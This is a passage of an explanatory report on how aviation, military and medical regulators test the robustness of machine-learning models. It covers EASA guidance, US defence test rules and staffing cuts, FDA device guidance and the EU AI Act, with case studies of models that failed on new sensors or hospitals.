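Developers usually train a model on large computers with 32-bit numbers. An aircraft's computer has less memory and power, so engineers may round the parameters to 8 bits, which leaves 256 possible values. For parameters between −1 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart, and rounding shifts each parameter by up to 0.004. If a neuron multiplies 1,000 inputs, all close to 1, by one parameter each and adds the results, most of the shifts cancel and the sum typically changes by about 0.07. It could change by nearly 4 if all the shifts went the same way. These changes may give an image a different answer if its score is close to the threshold.

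The converted model is therefore a slightly different function, and evidence about the original does not automatically apply to it. Under objective IMP-06, applicants verify that the conversion has not damaged the model's properties. They then verify the converted model's stability again under IMP-09 and its robustness in adverse conditions under IMP-10. An applicant with a mathematical proof about the 32-bit network would need either a new proof for the 8-bit one or a proven limit on how far the two networks' outputs can differ. Research papers usually report results for the trained model before conversion, so an applicant who relies on a published method still has to do this work.

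### Frozen models and limited criticality

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, quotes EASA as saying that its current proposal does not permit continuous or online learning during operations in certified environments. Developers instead retrain the model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. This keeps the model in service the same as the one the applicant tested, but a camera-based system that performs badly at a snowy airport will go on doing so until its makers collect new images, retrain it and repeat the relevant verification. EASA relies on monitoring in service to reveal such problems.

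The other restriction concerns how much harm a failure could do. EASA will at first accept models from supervised learning only if the component contains nothing at level A or B. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels, it will accept only level D. It cites limited experience with its guidance and a lack of ready methods for meeting some objectives at the highest levels. Designers sometimes lower the level of one part because another part would catch its errors, but EASA does not allow this inside a learned component.

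EASA's limit falls close to the point where testing stops being practical. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would need 820 years to demonstrate the permitted failure rate for level A, about eight years for level B and a month for level C. A runway camera that guides an automatic landing unaided belongs at level A, so EASA would not accept it. A camera that supports a pilot who is also watching the runway could qualify at level C, if its failure would be classed as no worse than major.

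EASA separately classifies systems by authority. At Level 1 the system assists, and a human decides and acts. At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions, while a human oversees all of them and can override the system. At Level 3 the system has full authority, and a human monitors it remotely or not at all. The 2024 paper covers only Levels 1 and 2. Low authority does not imply low criticality, because a purely advisory system can still cause a serious accident if a tired crew believes wrong advice.

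### MLEAP and the search for usable methods

EASA commissioned the MLEAP research project to find out which existing methods could meet the hardest objectives. The project ran from 2022 to 2024 with a budget of €1.475 million. EASA asked the partners, Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis, for methods and tools that would give "guarantees" on the completeness and representativeness of data, on generalisation, and on robustness. The partners surveyed the literature and picked promising methods. They tried the data-quality methods first on toy data, then on larger data sets they knew well, and finally on aviation tasks.

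| Task | What the model does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic speech recognition | Transcribes controllers' spoken instructions despite noise, accents and fast speech | At most 10% of words wrong |
| Aircraft damage inspection | Finds dents and lightning strikes in images | 95% accuracy |
| Drone collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | Reproduces the lookup tables that tell a drone how to avoid other aircraft | Complete agreement with the tables |

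The first two targets are far below what a safety assessment would require. If one word in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a controller's ten-word instruction is transcribed correctly only 35% of the time. Counting words also gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a wrong greeting. For damage inspection, accuracy is a poor measure because damage is rare. If 2% of the images show damage, a model that never reports any is 98% accurate. The partners did describe their aim as finding all or most of the damage, which recall measures. These were research targets, and nobody proposed approving a system based on them.

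In collision avoidance, the tables give the right answer for each entry, so engineers have a complete specification, which image recognition lacks. The network also takes only a few numbers as input, while a camera model takes thousands or millions.

In *MLEAP Final Report* (2024), Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues drew on more than 80 references to identify over fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. Ideally, a tool would measure each factor separately, but none that they tried could isolate even a subset of them, mainly because most had not been designed to assess these properties. In the experiments, the tools gave usable information about tables and images but nothing helpful about speech data. The team still found the results encouraging and dismissed few methods, but concluded that no tool was sufficient alone and that experts have to interpret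 each tool's output. It advised using the operational design domain to specify what data to collect, and the trained model's behaviour to find what the collection lacks.

The project's results on generalisation were weaker, with inconclusive findings on bounds for deep networks, and Galibert and colleagues warn that some bounds can mislead. Certain measures use the overall size of a network's parameters to predict how well it will do on new data, and smaller values are supposed to be better. With some of these measures, a developer who chose the network with the smallest value would tend to choose a worse one. An applicant could therefore satisfy the wording of LM-04 with a number that has no bearing on safety, or that does harm if used to guide the design.

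The project found that most robustness properties engineers can prove are local, meaning they hold only in the neighbourhood of one input. An engineer might prove for each of 15,000 test images that no tiny change to the pixels alters the answer. That would leave every input outside those 15,000 small neighbourhoods unproved, while LM-12 concerns the whole domain. Galibert and colleagues also distinguish changes at different semantic levels, from pixels to objects, scenes and whole scenarios, and a proof about pixels does not cover a lorry parked on the runway.

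EASA had hoped that MLEAP would in the medium term lift some of the remaining limits on machine learning in safety-critical uses. EASA's rule proposal, issued 18 months after the project's final report, still starts with applications of limited criticality. MLEAP gave applicants a much better idea of what to try, but the guarantees in its brief are still mostly unavailable for image and speech models.

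### Turning guidance into rules

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual fields. EASA's list of affected rules includes those on aircrew, air traffic control, drone airspace and aerodromes.

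The proposal EASA described to Halldale keeps much of the substance of the 2024 concept paper. Applicants would still define the operational domain, keep their data sets independent, and verify performance and robustness. EASA also names behaviour on data from outside the intended domain as a specific concern. The restrictions on criticality and on learning in service carry over. The proposal differs mainly in reach and legal purpose, because it is the basis for specifications that would apply across aviation. EASA also puts more weight on what happens after approval. Organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep traceable records. This monitoring would help with slow deterioration, but less with a rare failure that first shows up as an accident.

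The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has asked for something stricter. It told Halldale that AI must meet "the same standards as any other system" in civil aviation, and that systems whose decisions nobody can understand or track are unsuitable. If this means following the same process, most neural networks are ruled out because their parameters can't be traced to requirements. The other reading is that AI must be equally safe, in which case the dispute is about which new evidence can replace the old. EASA takes this second view, maintaining that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations and asking for additional evidence and controls.

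EASA took comments from June to 12 August 2026 on a proposed third issue of the concept paper. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. It also covers Level 3, where a human may be absent from the operation. EASA is extending its guidance to these harder cases while the methods for simpler ones remain incomplete.

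Much of the missing detail should come from industry. A joint group of the European standards body EUROCAE and its US counterpart SAE International is writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft and ground systems. EASA's 2024 paper relies on industry standards of this kind, for example to set out how applicants define the parameters of an operational design domain. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) recorded the standard as unpublished on 2 October, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information, worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. Until the standard is published, each applicant has to negotiate the details with the regulator.

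EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", unlike other avionics software. That description fits training, where chance usually determines the starting parameters and the order of the images, but a frozen model that repeats the same arithmetic always gives the same output for the same image.

### The United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) released its first AI roadmap in July 2024, more than four years after EASA's, as The Air Current reported. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan for developing assurance methods, with seven guiding principles but no counterpart to EASA's numbered objectives. One principle separates learned AI, whose parameters no longer change, from AI that continues to learn in use. Another is to proceed incrementally, which in practice means starting as Europe does, with frozen models in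 roles where a failure does limited harm.

The FAA then planned a policy statement for late 2024. According to Unmanned Airspace, the FAA would use it to tell applicants to disclose any use of AI and to discuss a route to certification early in development, and would take a direct part in these projects because they are novel. A company with a learned component would therefore negotiate with the FAA, case by case, over what evidence to provide. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a US research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, evaluates verification methods that such a company might offer as evidence. Its premise is that engineers are still unsure how to certify these systems with confidence, even in collision avoidance, where they have the clearest specification to check a network against.

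## What military testers ask for

The US Department of Defense sets the requirements for its weapons, pays for them, tests them and uses them, whereas civil aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator that doesn't buy or fly the aircraft. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to make testers more independent of buyers. The office oversees operational testing, in which troops try a system under realistic conditions, and reports the results to Congress.

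### What combat changes

An opponent who discovers a weakness in a model will use it again, whereas the weather doesn't respond to how badly a runway camera performs in fog. If a decoy fools a target detector half the time and decoys appear in 2% of the test scenes, they add one percentage point to the measured error. If the enemy then puts decoys in every scene, the error rises to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Calculations that assume a constant failure rate, like those for aircraft, can't account for this.

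Data are also scarce. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, December 2021) points out that developers can photograph pedestrians from any angle but can't do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. If testers have 30 good images of a launcher and the model finds it in all of them, they can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten. Synthetic images can add to the set, but they depend on assumptions about how the launcher looks in the field.

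The third difference is the consequences of waiting. An airline can ground a doubtful aircraft and lose money. A ship's crew under attack from drones has to use some defence, so it may reasonably accept a new system with known faults if the old one is worse.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, software may find and rank targets, but an operator chooses which to engage. People still dispute the boundary between the two, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, calls for an update.

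Both kinds of weapon must work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" and be "sufficiently robust to minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a weapon that mistakes a decoy for a target has failed even if every part works as designed.

The glossary defines "minimize" as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, so the risk need not be the lowest possible. The directive gives no figure for "acceptable". It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and it requires tests to show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". As in European aviation, each project's own requirements therefore set the pass mark.

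Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Exceptions include operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by hitting objects such as incoming missiles. A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially, so a large enough distribution shift in effect cancels the approval. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing.

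Under the directive, testers must also confirm that a weapon's algorithms can be quickly reprogrammed with new data, whereas EASA wants the model frozen. Military users need fast updates because the enemy will change tactics, but each update makes some of the test evidence obsolete. The department must therefore check after every change that critical safety features still work.

### A test set that developers never see

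The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out procedures for operational testing and live fire testing. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage its weapons do. Developers of learned systems normally use three sets of data, and the manual adds a fourth.

| Dataset | Purpose | Available to developers? |
|---|---|---|
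| Training | Fits the model's parameters | Yes |
| Validation | Measures learning and helps choose settings | Yes |
| Test | Shows what the trained model can and cannot do | Yes |
| Independent test | Assesses operational performance | No |

The independent set may contain real data, synthetic data or both, but no item from the other three sets. Testers build it around existing military scenarios and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. It includes both samples similar to the training data and out-of-distribution samples, which are meant to show how the model performs under changing conditions. The program manager must give testers access to the developers' data and models, but the testers do not share their own set.

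Withholding the test data stops developers from submitting whichever of many models does best on it. As in aviation, the test set becomes less useful if developers retrain a failed model and the testers reuse the same images. Enlarging the independent set over time, as the manual suggests, helps.

Test data can satisfy the rule against shared items and still closely resemble the training data. Two video frames of the same tank, taken a second apart, are different items but nearly the same picture. The manual lists measuring the difference between the test and training data as one way to judge a test, but it leaves the choice of measure to the testers.

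Military testers also treat out-of-distribution data differently from aviation testers. A landing camera can alert the pilot and shut down when it detects snow. An air defence system has to keep working in whatever conditions the enemy picks, so testers need to know how badly it performs in unfamiliar conditions and whether it detects that they are unfamiliar.

### Attacks on the model

Live fire tests must include four kinds of attack on AI. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data used to build or test the model. Evasion means deceiving the finished model, for instance with an adversarial example, and interrogation means querying it to learn something useful. The glossary defines the fourth, extraction, as retrieving information from data using AI techniques, which describes ordinary data analysis. Security researchers normally use the word for stealing a model or its training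 data, and testers presumably should too.

The Department of Defense manual uses weaker wording for tests of the model by itself, which "may include" performance under adversarial attack. It also sets no threat model, so one tester could add random noise to the images, another could calculate the most damaging change to each pixel, and both could report that they had tested evasion. Neither result would show whether an enemy could carry out the attack on a battlefield, a question that the research agency DARPA is addressing in its SABER programme.

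### Testing the whole system

Military testers require the model to be tested inside the complete system, including how it works with other components and with its operators. Suppose a detector finds 95% of missile launchers and wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles. On a test set in which half the vehicles are launchers, 99% of its alerts are correct. In the field, perhaps one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher. Among 100,000 vehicles, the detector finds 95 of the 100 launchers and raises 999 false alarms, so only 9% of its alerts are correct. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but the system works in the field only if analysts can reject about ten false alarms for every launcher found without growing careless.

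Under the manual, testers examine such effects by assessing how much work the system can handle, how well users can predict what it will do, even outside its expected limits, and whether users notice and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

Testers must also consider what happens when engineers compress a model or convert it for different hardware. A drone's small processor may need a version with rounded or fewer parameters, and overall accuracy can hide the errors this causes. If ten of 1,000 test images show camouflaged launchers, and compression makes the model miss five more of those ten but changes nothing else, overall accuracy falls by only half a percentage point. EASA has applicants verify stability and robustness again after conversion. The American wording, that evaluation "will consider" the effects, leaves more to the tester's judgment.

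### No pass mark, and no procedure for generative AI

The manual contains no numerical threshold for robustness, and its glossary defines accuracy, precision and recall but not robustness. One number could hardly suit both a maintenance scheduler and a missile interceptor. In aviation, the permitted failure rate depends on the severity of the harm, but the manual has no table linking the two. Under the manual, a risk assessment sets the scope of testing, and performance targets come from each program's requirements.

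The manual focuses on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Military experiments, including flights of the Air Force's X-62A test aircraft, already use reinforcement learning. Weapons that use the excluded techniques still have to be tested, because Directive 3000.09 applies whatever technique a weapon uses and the department's general rules on operational testing remain in force. But testers have no agreed procedure for tasks such as building an independent test set for a model that writes battle plans.

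Two guidebooks cover developmental testing, the earlier stage in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February. A companion on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025) is dated September, and its subjects include adversarial testing, backup systems that take over during operation, and task-by-task certification. The office responsible acknowledges in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the necessary methods and tools "are still emerging".

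Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It sets out how to put the ministry's ethical principles for AI into practice and covers governance, development and assurance over a system's whole life. It is closer in purpose to an organisation-wide policy than to the American manual, which explains how to prepare and run a test.

### A targeting model that was confidently wrong

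In 2021, Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a failure that an independent test set should catch, Defense One reported. An experimental target recognition model first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When testers switched to another sensor, looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, the model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

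The 90% in the article's headline is the model's confidence in its own answers after the switch, not its accuracy before it. Simpson found this confidence more worrying than the low accuracy. If it had been justified, 900 of every 1,000 answers would have been correct, but only about 250 were. An operator who ignored every answer below 80% confidence might have filtered out very little. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

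The case is useful but limited evidence. Simpson gave approximate figures and no sample size, and no enemy was involved. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also all changed at once, so his account doesn't show which change made performance worse.

Poor conditions have also reduced the accuracy of a fielded system, the software that helps analysts find targets in the Pentagon's Maven programme. Military Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that the software was about 60% accurate, falling below 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were 84% accurate. The software may have improved since then.

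### What testers say they lack

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a US National Academies committee for the Air Force, describes a test process based on comparing expected with actual performance. That works when a requirement states what to expect, but for a learned component testers often have only labelled examples to compare with. The committee concluded that the Air Force could not successfully adopt AI without significantly better testing. It wanted testing to continue throughout a system's life instead of in separate developmental and operational phases.

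In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looked at the whole US Department of Defense. One of its concerns was "hidden AI", meaning learned components that testers don't know are there, and it recommended contracts that require suppliers to disclose them. CNAS also asked for shared, validated simulation tools, so that each program doesn't build its own, and for measurable versions of the department's ethical principles. Without these, a tester told to check that a system is "equitable" has nothing like a detection rate to measure.

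These are mostly requests for information, equipment and agreed measures. A better algorithm for training robust models would not supply them.

### Fewer people to do the testing

In May 2025, five months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut work that was redundant or not required by law. He expected to save $300 million a year. The office went from 126 civilian posts, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). By January 2026 it had grown back to 45, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

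The office also oversaw fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some had finished testing, been cancelled or been merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The workload per person still grew, from about two programs for each authorised post before the cuts to nearly four at the January staffing level. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee programs in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

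Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) also reports that the office abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies, and that in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on a fast-track route that skips some of the usual acquisition steps. GAO identified a risk but did not report any case of a defective weapon reaching troops unnoticed. With fewer testers, though, the absence of reported defects is weaker evidence that there are none than it used to be.

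A separate office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 was also short of staff. It had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

### The 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the strategy, the department should treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". It should put new commercial models into use within 30 days of public release and make suppliers' ability to deliver them a primary purchasing criterion.

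The strategy also orders the removal of "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the strategy treats testing itself as an obstacle, rather than just wanting tests to be easier to run. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Federal law requires operational tests for major weapons, so the board can't waive those. The requirement for a withheld dataset with out-of-distribution samples comes from a departmental manual, so the board could presumably waive it.

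The strategy directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to set measures of deployment speed, use of AI systems and effect on missions. The office must also write benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, which become another purchasing criterion. The memorandum sets no measure of robustness. In June, President Trump issued his own order to speed up military adoption of AI (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

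Generative AI is spreading fastest. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* described GenAI.mil, a platform launched in December 2025 to offer commercial generative models to the department's three million personnel. Another project under the strategy is developing AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Such a planning assistant can fall outside both sets of rules, because Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons and the test manual excludes generative AI.

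An AI tool's errors may be hard to spot. In a trial that Breaking Defense (2025) covered, AI planning aids produced plans faster but made subtle mistakes, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. An expert would notice these mistakes, but the tool is supposed to save experts' time.

### Speed and independent testing

The case for fielding a new system quickly depends on how troops manage without it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports in *Beyond Targeting* that an Army unit with Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Hegseth made the argument in a remark quoted by Defense News: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

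Simple arithmetic can support fielding a new defence without further testing. Suppose ten drones attack a base every week, and the present defence lets three through while the new one would let one through. Delaying the new defence for a year of further testing would allow about 104 extra hits. The enemy might know a trick that makes the new defence let eight through, but fielding it immediately still gives fewer expected hits if the chance of such a trick is below two in seven.

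But without an independent test, the commander gets that probability from the people who built or bought the system. The calculation also leaves out friendly aircraft that the new defence might shoot down. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was the Pentagon's first AI chief, accepts that competition with China is real. He warned in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that rushing systems out means discovering on the battlefield that they don't work, while an adversary is trying to defeat them.

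The strategy calls for learning in the field, with feedback from operators within days. This suits software whose users can see its mistakes. But a detector that overlooks a launcher produces no error message, and the mistake may never be discovered. The problem gets worse as the number of targets grows. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days in 2026, or about 340 a day. Even if only 1% were misidentified, that would be three or four wrong targets a day. Critics have blamed overreliance on AI for civilian deaths in that campaign, but old maps, poor intelligence and human error can also cause such deaths.

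Testing can fit within the 30 days if testers already hold a labelled, withheld dataset for the task. They can run a new model on it in hours and spend the remaining time on attacks and trials with operators. The slow part is collecting and labelling the data beforehand, and keeping it current as the enemy changes tactics. This work requires permanent staff and reliable storage. DOT&E has lost many of its staff, and GAO found that a halt to a support contract disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months.

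## What medical regulators ask for, and how devices fail in new hospitals

Hospitals already use machine-learning models on large numbers of patients, so medicine has a record of how they behave in service, which aviation mostly lacks. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI by January 2025, according to one of its directors, quoted in 24x7's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance for AI-Enabled Devices*. FDA reviewers weigh a device's benefits against its risks, and the agency has no general table of permitted failure rates like the one for aircraft. A device that misses one tumour in ten may therefore be acceptable if doctors without it miss two in ten.

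### Three routes to the US market

Most AI devices reach patients through 510(k) clearance. The company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. This means the new device has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The other two routes involve a fuller review.

| Route | Typical device | What the company must show | Plan to monitor performance after sale |
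|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Low or moderate risk, with a similar device on the market | Equivalence to the earlier device | FDA generally does not require one |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, with nothing similar on the market | Safety and effectiveness under controls that the FDA sets for the new type | FDA may require one for the whole type |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Safety and effectiveness, from the company's own scientific evidence | FDA may make one a condition of approval |

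Equivalence to an older device is a weaker argument for a learned component than for a surgical clamp. Two clamps of the same shape and steel will probably break in the same way, so the older one's record is evidence about the newer one. But models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays with the same average accuracy may fail on different patients, because their makers trained them on different images. A new model therefore needs its own evidence from the hospitals where doctors will use it.

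### Evidence across hospitals, scanners and patient groups

The FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes the evidence the agency wants and covers a device's whole life, from design to withdrawal. The draft came out in January 2025 and is still not final. The FDA put the final version on a lower-priority list for fiscal 2026 but has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, as Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. Two large trade associations objected that the draft partly repeats existing guidance, according to McCarty (2025) in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*. Even the final version will contain recommendations rather than binding rules, although reviewers can ask a company for any information they need to judge its device.

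Under the draft, developers should have no access to the test data, which should generally come from hospitals that supplied no development data. The FDA explains that if every patient with a disease went through the same scanner, a model may learn to recognise the scanner instead of the disease. The model would still score well on test images from the same hospital, because they would contain the same false clue.

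The FDA generally considers one test site too few and suggests that at least three US sites in different regions may be appropriate. Three is still a small sample. Suppose one hospital in five has equipment or procedures that make a model fail. Three randomly chosen sites would have a 51% chance (0.8³) of including none of these hospitals. Testing more patients at the same sites wouldn't change that, and a company would need 14 sites to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

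Companies should also report results separately by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. They need enough patients for a statistically firm result in a group only if they make a specific claim about that group. The breakdown can reveal a severe failure in a small group but can't rule out a moderate one. For example, if a test includes 20 cancer patients over 80 and the device finds 18 of the cancers, its true detection rate in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

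The draft mentions robustness in one sentence of its advice on validation. Companies should assess, as appropriate to the risk, how well a model performs under "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use". European aviation guidance also uses the word "foreseeable", and in both cases the company chooses which changes to test and what counts as passing. Where a doctor makes the final decision, the FDA wants evidence of how the doctor and the device perform together. This can come from a reader study, in which radiologists interpret the same images with and without the software.

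The FDA treats deliberate attacks as a cybersecurity issue. It lists data poisoning and model evasion among the threats and suggests adversarial training, which means training on deliberately altered inputs. It warns that this may reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs and asks companies to explain how they manage the trade-off. The minimum tests it names are penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, in which they feed it malformed data. An X-ray with slightly altered pixels is still a valid file, so a model could pass both tests and still be easy to fool.

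The FDA is also considering how to regulate generative AI. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises. The discussion paper rates risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time RAPS, the professional society for regulatory staff, published its report *GenAI*.

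### Updates approved in advance

A company normally needs new permission from the FDA before it changes a device in a way that could significantly affect safety. This discourages companies from retraining models to keep up with new scanners and patients. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The FDA's current guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

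Suppose a company sells a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays from two brands of scanner, and the company expects to support a third brand later.

1. The company describes the planned change in its application: it will retrain the model to accept images from the third brand, for the same disease and the same kinds of patient.
2. It writes a modification protocol. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, lists the protocol's parts as data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. The company might commit to finding at least 90% of collapsed lungs on the new scanner, with no loss on the old ones.
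3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the change, such as the risk that learning the new scanner's images makes the model worse on the others, and explains how it will control them.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. When images from the new scanner become available, the company retrains and tests the model. If the new version passes, the company releases it without a further application. If the company also wants the model to detect pneumonia, that change is outside the plan and needs the usual review.

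The guidance also covers models that update themselves automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. Nobody reviews a new version of such a model before it reaches patients, so the protocol has to cover in advance every problem a reviewer would have caught. EASA's current proposal for aviation rules out learning in service.

In such a plan, comparing every version with the one the FDA originally authorised prevents small losses from adding up. If each version is instead compared with the one before and may be up to one percentage point worse, ten updates can lower performance by ten points without any of them breaking the rule. Similarly, the FDA requires a competitor that uses an updated device as its predicate to compare its own product with the version from before the updates. This prevents versions that the FDA never examined individually from becoming the standard for later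 devices, but it also means that the standard doesn't rise when updates improve the predicate.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

In Europe, a medical AI device will have to satisfy both the existing medical device regulations and the AI Act. The AI Act classifies a device as high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by those regulations, or a safety component of one, and it must need an independent assessment before sale. Most software that helps diagnose patients meets both conditions.

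Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use. For robustness, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within itself or in its surroundings, and the article mentions backup systems as one way to do this. If a system continues to learn in service, its provider must guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become later training data. The paragraph on cybersecurity covers data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

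This division differs from the one in most research papers. Work on "adversarial robustness" mainly helps a provider comply with the cybersecurity paragraph. A change of scanner or patient population falls under the robustness paragraph, because the inconsistency comes from the system's surroundings.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these general duties into tests. A provider that follows one is legally presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting the standards for high-risk AI, including one on accuracy and robustness, but the work ran late. Lawmakers postponed the obligations partly so that companies would have the standards first, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains.

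The postponement is part of a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was in force by late July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028. The duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education start earlier, on 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* states that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain Article 15.

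The law also includes measures to reduce duplication. The European Commission must ask the standards bodies for single standards that serve both the AI Act and product law. Where product law already contains equivalent requirements for AI, the Commission can limit the AI Act's application. Orrick gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for the act that clarifies these rules, so a device maker might not learn exactly which duties apply until the day those duties begin. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act with fewer direct obligations. In December 2025, the Commission proposed the same move for medical devices in a separate revision of the device regulations.

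### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration of why test data should come from other hospitals. The researchers collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then tested them on new X-rays from the same source and from the others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from elsewhere.

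They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those sources but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The hospitals' different pneumonia rates explain much of the difference. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% at NIH. Another network could identify which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. A rule that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH one would have scored 0.86 on the combined test set.

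Zech and colleagues then resampled the data to control the pneumonia rate at each of the two sources. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own sources. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the network scored higher on its own sources, where recognising the hospital helped it predict pneumonia, but it did not improve in Indiana.

Such a model might pass many robustness tests. If it relies on a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of each X-ray, its answer may stay the same under sensor noise and small pixel changes, even though the marker is not a sign of disease.

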